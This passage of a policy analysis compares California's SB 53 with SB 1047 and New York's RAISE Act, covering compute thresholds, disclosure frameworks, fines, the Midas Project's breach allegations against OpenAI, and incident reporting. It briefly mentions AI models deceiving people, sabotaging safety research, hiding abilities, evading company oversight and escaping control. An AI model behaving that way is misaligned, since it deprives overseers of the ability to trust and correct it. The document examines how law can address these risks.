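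On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms as well as more compute, and that a law relying on the 10^26 threshold alone could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had been proposing 10^25 since June. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. That belief flatters Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it. Still, a company has little to gain from exaggerating how many of its own models fall outside a law while asking lawmakers to cover them.

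At the August hearing, Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, also asked whether the threshold should be lowered now that less capable models were doing dangerous things too. She mentioned that one of the models in the company's own break-ins was not a frontier model.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In late November, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal legislation, Sacks warned that a threshold of 10^25 operations could burden smaller developers and help their better-funded competitors, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. He put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That may be right for the very largest models, but Anthropic says some models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of that amount.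 His concern about small firms is stronger, but under a law built like SB 53, a startup caught by the lower threshold would have only the basic duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

This evidence partly supports Newsom's objection. He was right that compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, and his phrase "false sense of security" fits a frontier AI law that most of a leading company's new models may escape. He was also right about adaptability, since better algorithms will make any fixed number out of date. But the models that may escape are general-purpose systems from one of the richest AI companies, much more like Birch's model than Cedar's, and not the small, specialised ones he warned about. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring in Birch and probably many of the missing Claude models, though not Cedar, so the evidence counts more against the number 10^26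 than against using compute as a first filter.

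## How did disclosure replace liability, audits and shutdown duties?

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care and let the state sue those that didn't. SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Wiener kept whistleblower protection and incident reporting in narrower forms. Most of the other duties disappeared or became disclosure requirements.

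The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the signed version of SB 53, as copied by AGORA, for a company large enough to be subject to every duty in both bills.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | No duty, though the opening findings mention "due care" |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remained | No ban |
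| Shutdown | Be able to carry out a full shutdown before training began | No mention |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit and a public, redacted report | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Safety document | Detailed protocol that an outsider could check | Framework describing the company's approach to ten topics |
| Test results | Keep records good enough for others to repeat the tests | Publish a summary |
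| Compliance statement | Send one to the Attorney General every year, signed by a senior officer | None |
| False statements | Illegal only if they broke another state law | Illegal unless reasonable and made in good faith |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the model's compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

### Reasonable care and the release ban

Defenders of SB 1047 thought its opponents had exaggerated the duty of care. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default standard in common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. If he was right, leaving the duty out of SB 53 changed less than it seems, because someone injured by a careless AI company can still sue for negligence. SB 53 explicitly leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

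The omission does change who can act and when. A negligence suit usually starts after someone has been hurt, and that person must prove the company's carelessness caused the injury. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued over a violation that merely threatened public safety and sought an injunction. The release ban would have given the court a clear reason to keep a model off the market. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek only a fine against a developer.

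A company may therefore release a model it has judged catastrophically dangerous, if its framework allows the release and it reports the assessment honestly. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required the company to publish its reasons for the release and the limits of the tests it relied on. The signed law requires only summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the other steps the company took under its framework.

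California has since turned to older law. In mid-November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a series of cybersecurity incidents. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a centuries-old doctrine about conduct that harms or endangers the community at large.

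SB 53 has no duty of care, but a developer can still be taken to court for alleged carelessness. The state will have to persuade a judge that an old doctrine applies to the testing of AI models, whereas SB 1047 would have created a duty for that purpose.

### The shutdown duty

When Wiener expanded SB 53 on 8 July 2025, he left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to carry out a full shutdown. The expanded bill instead required developers to describe how they would monitor and respond to critical safety incidents, including whom they would notify and how soon. A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also required them to say whether they could promptly shut down the copies of their models that they owned and controlled. The committee's staff stressed that this was only a disclosure requirement, so a developer could lawfully have answered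 that it had no such ability.

By September that item had gone too, and its removal drew so little attention that the staff's list of significant changes to the bill omits it. The signed law requires a company to describe its approach to "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", but never uses the word "shutdown". Most companies would probably struggle to write a convincing plan for a dangerous incident without saying that they can switch the model off. A company that promises this in its framework is legally bound to keep the promise, but the law doesn't require companies to make it.

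The September amendments also removed the audits that the committee had added in July, which were to begin in 2030. The July bill would also have required a company to disclose how long outside testers had access to a model before its release, whether they were independent, and what limits the company had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public. Under the signed law, a company must disclose only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and it seems free to report that they weren't involved.

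### How SB 53 binds a company

A large frontier developer first has to write a frontier AI framework. In it, the company must explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, and handles the risk that a model used in-house will get around the company's oversight. The remaining topics are administrative, such as who in the company makes sure all this happens and when the company will update the framework.

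The company then publishes the framework on its website. It may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Companies must follow the frameworks they publish. The July bill required them to "write, implement" and publish their protocols. The signed law adds "comply with" and lists a company's failure to follow its own framework among the violations that can lead to a fine. Most of the September changes weakened the bill, but this one made its central duty more explicit.

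A company can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore weaken a safeguard and release a model before explaining the change. SB 1047 would have given developers the same 30 days, but they would still have had a duty to take reasonable care, regardless of what their protocols contained.

A company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer's report must summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. The law accepts a system card, a document many companies already publish to describe a new model and its safety tests, in place of a separate report. The framework must explain when the company considers a model modified enough to need a new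 report, so the company has some control over how often it reports.

A large developer must also assess the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The July bill would have made it publish those assessments, but the developer now sends Cal OES a confidential summary instead, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The last part of the system bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. SB 53 goes further here than SB 1047, whose clause on misleading statements about safety protocols prohibited only statements that already violated another state law. The September amendments added an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable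 under the circumstances. The exception does not cover breaches of the framework, so a company that breaches its framework because it sincerely misread it may still have broken the law.

Under the bill, the state doesn't decide how dangerous a model may be, which tests a company must run or what result should stop a release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in September that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and leaves developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk.

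### Fines for a $200 million model

If a large company spent $200 million on the computing power to train a model, SB 1047 would have capped the penalty at 10% of that cost ($20 million) for a first violation and 30% ($60 million) for any later one. SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation, which is 0.5% of the same cost.

The comparison is incomplete because the two bills' fines punish different things. SB 1047's fines would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's fines apply even if nobody is in danger, whenever a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework.

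| What happens | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The company breaks its own safety document and people are hurt | Up to $20 million, or $60 million for a later violation | Up to $1 million |
| The company breaks its own safety document and nobody is in danger | No fine, but the court could order it to comply | Up to $1 million |
| The company follows a weak safety document and people are hurt | Up to $20 million if it failed to take reasonable care, or $60 million for a later violation | No fine |

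SB 53 is harsher only in the middle row. That situation is probably the most common, since companies will presumably miss deadlines and skip tests far more often than their models kill anyone. The last row shows what the advocates gave up. Under SB 53, a company that promises little and keeps its promises faces no penalty, however much harm results.

The gap is wider than the first row shows, because under SB 1047 the Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. After a mass-casualty event, those would probably have been far larger than the fine. But one episode might involve several violations of SB 53, which has no rule for counting them. A company that leaves the same test out of its work on three models might have committed one violation or three. Twenty violations at the maximum penalty would equal SB 1047's limit for a first offence.

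In July the committee had proposed tiered fines for SB 53. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody would have cost at most $10,000, and a first offender could have avoided the fine by fixing the problem within 30 days. A knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe could have cost $1 million the first time and $10 million after that. The September amendments replaced these tiers with a single limit of $1 million and required fines to reflect the severity of the violation. This lowered the maximum fine for repeating the most serious violations, but it also removed the $10,000 limit for minor ones and the chance to avoid a fine by fixing the problem.

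The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a company could now owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error", and they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. A court that followed the instruction about severity would probably not impose the maximum for a late document, but the groups were right that there was no grace period.

SB 53's fines also apply only to large frontier developers. A startup like the hypothetical Alder, with a very large model and little revenue, has to meet only the law's basic duties. If it ignores them, SB 53 provides no fine, and the Attorney General would have to find another law to use.

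### The case for settling for disclosure

Advocates hoped Newsom would sign a disclosure bill, but they also argued for disclosure on its merits. Their first argument was that it produces evidence. Ten months after the law took effect, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) described SB 53 as a way to avoid regulating too early or too late, because lawmakers can use what companies disclose to write better rules. The paper is a sympathetic assessment, since one co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic.

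The committee staff's July analysis gives a more concrete example. If a company publishes the threshold at which it would consider a model dangerous, outside experts can test the model against that threshold and check whether the company's report is accurate. The staff also noted that companies' existing system cards varied so widely in detail that some models could falsely appear safer than others.

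The signed law only partly fixes that. Its findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law sets no common format, tests or thresholds. Two companies could measure the same danger differently, and readers would struggle to compare the results.

A second argument is that the law turns voluntary promises into enforceable ones. The committee's staff quote a letter of support in which Anthropic made this case. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and that without the law, companies might face growing pressure to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete. Sneha Revanur of Encode later described the same method.

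Anthropic also contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This is harsh on SB 1047, which also let developers write their own protocols and choose their own tests. The shutdown capability was a technical mandate, but the rest of SB 1047 mostly required companies to be careful and to prove that they had been.

SB 53 does make safety policies more enforceable. Before 2026 a company could quietly ignore its policy and risk only embarrassment. Now it risks a fine, and it can weaken the policy only by doing so publicly and giving a reason. But if competition pushes every company to cut its safeguards, SB 53 does not stop them from doing so one after another, each with a published justification. It relies on journalists, customers, employees and lawmakers to object.

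Advocates also presented disclosure as a foundation for later laws. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American AI regulation. The legislature wrote in the law's findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This finding imposes no duty, but it is the closest the law comes to SB 1047's central requirement, and it suggests the drafters knew transparency would not be enough.

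### How little a company can promise

Two more hypothetical companies illustrate the main weakness of this approach. Dogwood's framework promises that independent experts will test every new model for eight weeks before release, and that the company will delay the release if they find a serious danger. Elm promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" when its own staff think a model may be dangerous. Both then release equally capable models, Dogwood after only seven weeks of expert testing and Elm after almost no testing.

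Dogwood has broken the law and Elm probably has not, so Dogwood's lawyers may well advise it to promise less next year. A law that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to make fewer promises, or to make them so vague that nobody can show they were broken.

The law sets a low minimum. A framework has to address all ten topics, so a company that left one out would not have published a "compliant document". The Attorney General could perhaps argue that a sentence as empty as Elm's doesn't describe an approach at all. But the July bill required companies to describe their practices "in specific detail", and the signed law dropped those words. SB 1047 had gone further, requiring objective protocols that an outsider could check.

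Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed a framework should be as one thing California still has to decide, but the law gives the state few ways to decide it. Cal OES may issue regulations about federal substitutes for incident reporting, and the Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, but no agency has explicit authority to set standards for what a framework contains. In practice, the Attorney General would have to bring a case and let a court decide.

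Reputation may prevent some of this. The leading companies published safety policies before any law required them, partly to reassure customers, employees and governments, and people would notice if those policies suddenly became vague. The July analysis quotes Newsom's expert group, which expected a "race to the top" in safety practices only if transparency was combined with third-party verification, which SB 53 does not require. Nobody knows yet whether reputation alone will outweigh the incentive to promise less.

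### The first alleged breach

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune).

The allegation was based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying dangerous models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the policy's "high" category for cybersecurity, meaning it might help someone do serious damage by hacking. For models in that category, the policy called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did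 not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" that it had complied. It said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

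The critics responded on both the text and the facts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the policy was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

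The critics have the better argument on timing. If a company can wait until it is accused of breaking a promise to explain what the promise meant, the promise does not bind it very much. OpenAI's reading might still be correct. Its good faith would help protect its public statements about its compliance, but would be less useful as a defence for not following the policy, because the law has no good-faith exception for that.

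The discarded provisions might also have prevented this kind of dispute. SB 1047's requirement for objective and detailed protocols was aimed at this problem, and the July version of SB 53 would have required auditors to identify any passage too unclear to show whether the company had complied.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed. In late September, the office served OpenAI with a subpoena over a different matter. In its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, which presumably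 include SB 53.

By then the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of at least three violations during the year. Forlini and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a separate document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of danger and assigning it one of three risk tiers for each. One was loss of control, in which humans can no longer control an AI system. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers for them.

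OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment for loss of control.

This accusation looks harder to answer than the one in February because it depends less on interpreting an unclear sentence. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them privately, it still had to summarise the results when it released the models. OpenAI could argue that its other assessments were equivalent, but it had chosen to promise tiers in its framework.

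## Did the redesigned bills win signatures in California and New York?

Both states enacted a frontier AI law in 2025, but New York's sponsors had to give up much of their bill to get it signed. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December, after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with wording from SB 53.

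### What Newsom wrote when he signed

Newsom gave his reasons for signing SB 53 in a letter to the state Senate, as he had for vetoing SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he praised the bill for strengthening California's ability to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to critical safety incidents".

Newsom had raised five objections to SB 1047, and he clearly returned to only one of them. In 2024 he had refused to settle for a law that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis". Now he wrote that his experts' report "provides us with a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively", and that SB 53 built on it. He didn't mention compute thresholds, small models or high-risk uses, or discuss whether the law could keep pace with the technology. However, a press release from the same day does list the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations under "Responsiveness"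 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

When Newsom signed SB 53, he nearly reversed one of his objections to SB 1047. He had warned that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. SB 53 keeps the same compute threshold and requires less of developers, yet he wrote that it would give Californians "greater confidence" in how companies develop and deploy frontier models. If his 2024 warning was right, it applied at least as well to SB 53.

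Newsom was more consistent about federal regulation. In his veto message, he acknowledged that California might have to act alone, especially if Congress did nothing. A year later, he cited the continued absence of a federal framework and national safety standards as a reason for California to provide a "blueprint". He also asked the legislature to align SB 53 with any federal standards that were at least as protective, so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting rules.

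### Votes and positions

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first passage | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly | 48–16 | 45–7 (provisional) |
| Anthropic | Cautious support | Support |
| Google, Meta and OpenAI | Opposed | On neither official list |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Welcomed the veto | Opposed unless amended |

The unanimous Senate vote is weak evidence about the redesign, because in May 2025 the bill contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. A July vote in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is better evidence. The committee passed the expanded bill 10–0 when it still included yearly audits and fines of up to $10 million, so its members were willing to vote for more than Newsom eventually signed.

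The Assembly figure for SB 53 comes from the California Senate's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, which printed it on the night of the vote, before the roll call was available. It leaves 28 of the 80 members unaccounted for. Early counts can be well off. For SB 1047, Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI* gives the Assembly vote as 41–9, while the official history has 48–16. On the provisional figures, SB 53 did only slightly better than SB 1047. The legislature was never the main obstacle, since it had comfortably passed the stronger bill too.

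Companies changed their positions more than legislators did. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios. In September 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, and Google, Meta and OpenAI were not on the Senate's lists of supporters and opponents. The lists had 48 supporters, including the California Democratic Party, the University of California and the state's labour federation, and eight opponents, all business associations.

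A company's absence from the list doesn't prove that it was content with the bill. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest names spent millions on a last-ditch campaign against it. Companies can also let their trade associations oppose a bill publicly for them. But OpenAI and Meta were no longer openly asking the governor for a veto, which made signing easier.

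Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53 in a letter, complaining that the bill's threshold could sweep in harmless systems and miss smaller models with serious risks. It wanted rules based on capabilities, "deployment context, and specific use cases". The group mistakenly attacked a $100 million compute-cost threshold that SB 53 did not contain, but its argument was close to Newsom's in his 2024 veto message. He signed SB 53 anyway, which is good evidence that his complaints about thresholds and high-risk uses were not conditions for his signature.

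### Why Newsom signed this time

The new design is the most obvious explanation for Newsom's signature. By the time SB 53 reached him, it had no duty of care, release ban or audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to tech industry lobbying. The changes in company positions fit this account. They suggest that Wiener's concessions quieted his opponents, but not that Newsom personally insisted on each one.

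Newsom's office took part in the drafting. In the governor's press release, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". After the 2024 veto, Wiener had complained that he received no such input while he could still amend SB 1047. Newsom may therefore have required some of the cuts, but neither man has said which.

Newsom himself cited the expert report to explain why he signed SB 53. It gave him a respectable reason to sign in 2025 what he had called premature in 2024. In the press release, the report's three leaders gave the law a measured endorsement, writing that it "moves us towards" their principles of transparency and "trust but verify". That wording was accurate, because the bill had lost its main provision for verification. The report helps explain why Newsom signed a bill at all, but much less why he signed this one, since it could just as easily have justified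 a law with mandatory outside checks.

Politics had also changed. The US Senate had rejected a ban on state AI laws in July, but the threat of another attempt remained, and signing SB 53 let Newsom present California as filling a federal gap. President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, ten weeks after SB 53 became law, so it doesn't explain Newsom's decision to sign. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) reports that Newsom responded to the order by accusing Trump and his adviser David Sacks of "running a con".

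Wiener's direct talks with companies are harder to assess because no public record connects a particular company's request with a particular change. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, describes a "tumultuous year of negotiations", and Anthropic's support and the September amendments are what one would expect from successful talks.

All these things changed at once in California, so we can't tell from one signature which mattered most. New York is a rough comparison. Its legislature passed a bill that still banned releasing dangerous models, and its governor faced the same Congress but had no expert report of her own.

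### The bill Bores and Gounardes wrote

Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblymember with a background in computer science, drafted his bill with SB 1047's defeat in mind. MIT Technology Review (2025), which saw an unpublished draft that January, reported that he wanted to revive some of the California bill's ideas while addressing many of the concerns about it. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, also a Democrat, sponsored the Senate version.

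MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes a memo in which Bores asked AI developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 kept only the safety plan and the incident disclosures. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate had also required a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. Descriptions of the RAISE Act that credit it with audits are therefore out of date. Bores's office explained that state labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section. MultiState gives no comparable explanation for dropping the audits.

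The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), is recognisably a shortened SB 1047. Bores and Gounardes left out the shutdown duty, the state board and the rules for computing clusters, and made developers' duties begin before deployment instead of before training. They kept the written safety protocol, test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and a duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place. A developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and testing.

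They also kept several provisions that SB 53 had dropped or never included. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, as in SB 1047, while SB 53 allows 15 days. The Attorney General could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 1047 set its limits as percentages of a model's cost, which gave the same amounts for the cheapest model it covered but $50 million for a first violation involving a $500 million model. New York's fixed limits were therefore lower for the most expensive models, but its fines were harsher in another respect, because the state could impose them even if nobody had been hurt or endangered.

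One clause in the RAISE Act looks like a reply to the 2024 debate. Mark Surman of Mozilla had objected that a careful developer might be held responsible for harm done by someone who modified its model. Under the act, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

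The other clause extended the bill to models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. This partly addressed Newsom's complaint about smaller models, which SB 53 mostly left unaddressed. But it would not have covered a small firm that distilled another company's model, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

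### Hochul's rewrite

In New York, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it, agreeing to sign it in return for "chapter amendments" that legislators then pass as a separate bill. Hochul had until the end of the year to decide, and the bill would have died if she had done nothing.

In the week of 11 December, Governor Kathy Hochul sent the bill back with its whole text crossed out and replaced by language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState says she reportedly threatened a veto if the legislature refused. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she treated the proposal as her best offer and legislators could not accept it, an apparent stalemate that ended in a compromise.

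Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT. She had a point, since the legislature had not defined an "unreasonable" risk or an "appropriate" safeguard. Her amendments removed the duties that depended on those words instead of defining them.

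New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53 did, so it was not in force during the AI break-outs of summer 2026.

### How close New York came to SB 53

| | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the full duties, besides 10^26 operations | Training cost over $100 million | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
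| Release ban | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10%, then 30% of compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State power to make rules | Thresholds and audits | None | Very limited | Broad |

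The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the version that passed in June and copies SB 53's main definitions, two tiers of developer and ten framework topics. The switch from a cost test to a revenue test matters most for a company like the hypothetical Alder, which spends heavily on training but earns little. The June text would have applied to Alder in full, but the amended text gives it only the basic duties. City & State mentions that the original test would also have reached developers in countries such as China, who generally have lower revenues. The amendments removed distilled models from the act.

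The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, which runs from when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But they lost their definition of an incident, which makes the deadline less useful than it seems. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under the amended text, as in California, the theft must be reported only if it results in death or injury.

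They also changed the wording of the duty to publish a framework. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A framework as vague as the hypothetical Elm's, which promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards", would be harder to defend in New York.

The larger gain is probably a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can write whatever rules it needs to implement the law, and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. No California agency has that power under SB 53. The department is also an experienced regulator, and DWT says it has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade.

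In New York, large developers must pay for the office in proportional shares. California's Department of Justice told legislators that it could carry out SB 53 only with extra money. It estimated that it would need about $2 million a year, but it made that estimate when the bill still required incident reports to go to the Attorney General.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that lists their owners, offices and contacts. This looks a little like licensing, but the law gives the office no explicit power to reject a company because its models are unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company earning over $500 million.

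Gounardes called New York's final law "the strongest law in the country", while the New York Law Journal (2025) judged that it did not go substantively further than California's. Judging by the text, the Journal is closer to right about most of what developers must do from January 2027. Gounardes could still prove right if the new office makes demanding rules, which depends on future officials and governors.

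Companies readily accepted the final version. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction". Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology industry group, welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced the "patchwork" of state rules. But Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI regulation, had already announced that it would campaign against the law's author, Bores, in his run for Congress.

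### A different lesson or a different governor?

Bores and Gounardes read SB 1047's defeat differently from Wiener, at least at first. Wiener decided that the bill had failed because of liability, and he waited for Newsom's experts before adding new duties for developers. Bores was circulating a draft two months before those experts published anything. He and Gounardes simplified the California bill and tightened its wording on causation, but kept the release ban and large fines. Newsom's veto message had not mentioned the ban or the fines, so it did not rule out keeping them.

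The sponsors in the two states also worked under different rules. In California, Wiener had to settle the text before the legislature adjourned, because after that Newsom could only sign or veto it. In New York, the governor could sign a strong bill and have it weakened afterwards, so the sponsors risked less by proposing one. A bill that already matched SB 53 might have left them with nothing to concede in negotiations. It is unclear whether they planned this, but starting with a strong bill worked partly in their favour, and they ended with a law slightly stronger than California's. Bores said they had shown that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

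Like Newsom, Hochul refused the release ban and accepted a disclosure law, although she had not vetoed an AI safety bill or commissioned a report. This strengthens the case that the new design was decisive in California. The federal stalemate was not enough to get a stronger bill past a Democratic governor, and a disclosure bill could win a signature without support from the governor's own experts.

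Hochul's signature depended partly on Newsom's, however. By December she could copy a law that the largest companies were already preparing to follow, and she presented her own as a "unified benchmark" with California's. Without SB 53, she might have vetoed the RAISE Act, or had to bargain over its original text and left more of it in place. The RAISE Act's sponsors may have made it easier for her to replace their text with California's. In New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), issued the day Newsom signed SB 53, they urged New York to follow by stressing how alike the two bills were.

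Trump's order probably affected Hochul's decision to sign the RAISE Act more than it affected the bill's text. She had proposed her rewrite by the day he signed the order. Eight days later she signed the act, writing that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Defying Washington gave her a reason to sign a bill, but she did not restore what she had cut. DWT warns that the California and New York laws could now be "prime targets" for a federal challenge.

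## What does incident reporting catch, and why did the 2026 OpenAI hack fall outside it?

Incident reporting was probably the duty in SB 1047 that was easiest to reconcile with Newsom's veto message, which didn't mention it. Newsom had asked for regulation based on evidence about AI systems and their capabilities, and a report that a model has done something dangerous is that kind of evidence. Reporting also requires little of a developer until something goes wrong, and officials don't have to decide in advance which models are risky.

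SB 53 follows the advice of Governor Newsom's expert group to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Both are useful because a developer can see what its models do in-house, while outsiders may notice harm that the developer has missed or does not want to disclose. The legislature wrote in the law's findings, which AGORA reproduces, that reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

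Officials handling an emergency need a few serious incident reports quickly, while lawmakers studying how AI's dangers are developing need many more, including near misses, because most warning signs appear before anybody gets hurt. The expert group's advice to start with a short list of harms is sensible for emergencies, but the kind of study Newsom had called for in 2024 would need the broader set of reports.

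### How a report reaches the state

The reporting section of the law, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The report can be very short, but it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally. The developer may amend it later.

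If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to report it to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police. That authority need not be Cal OES.

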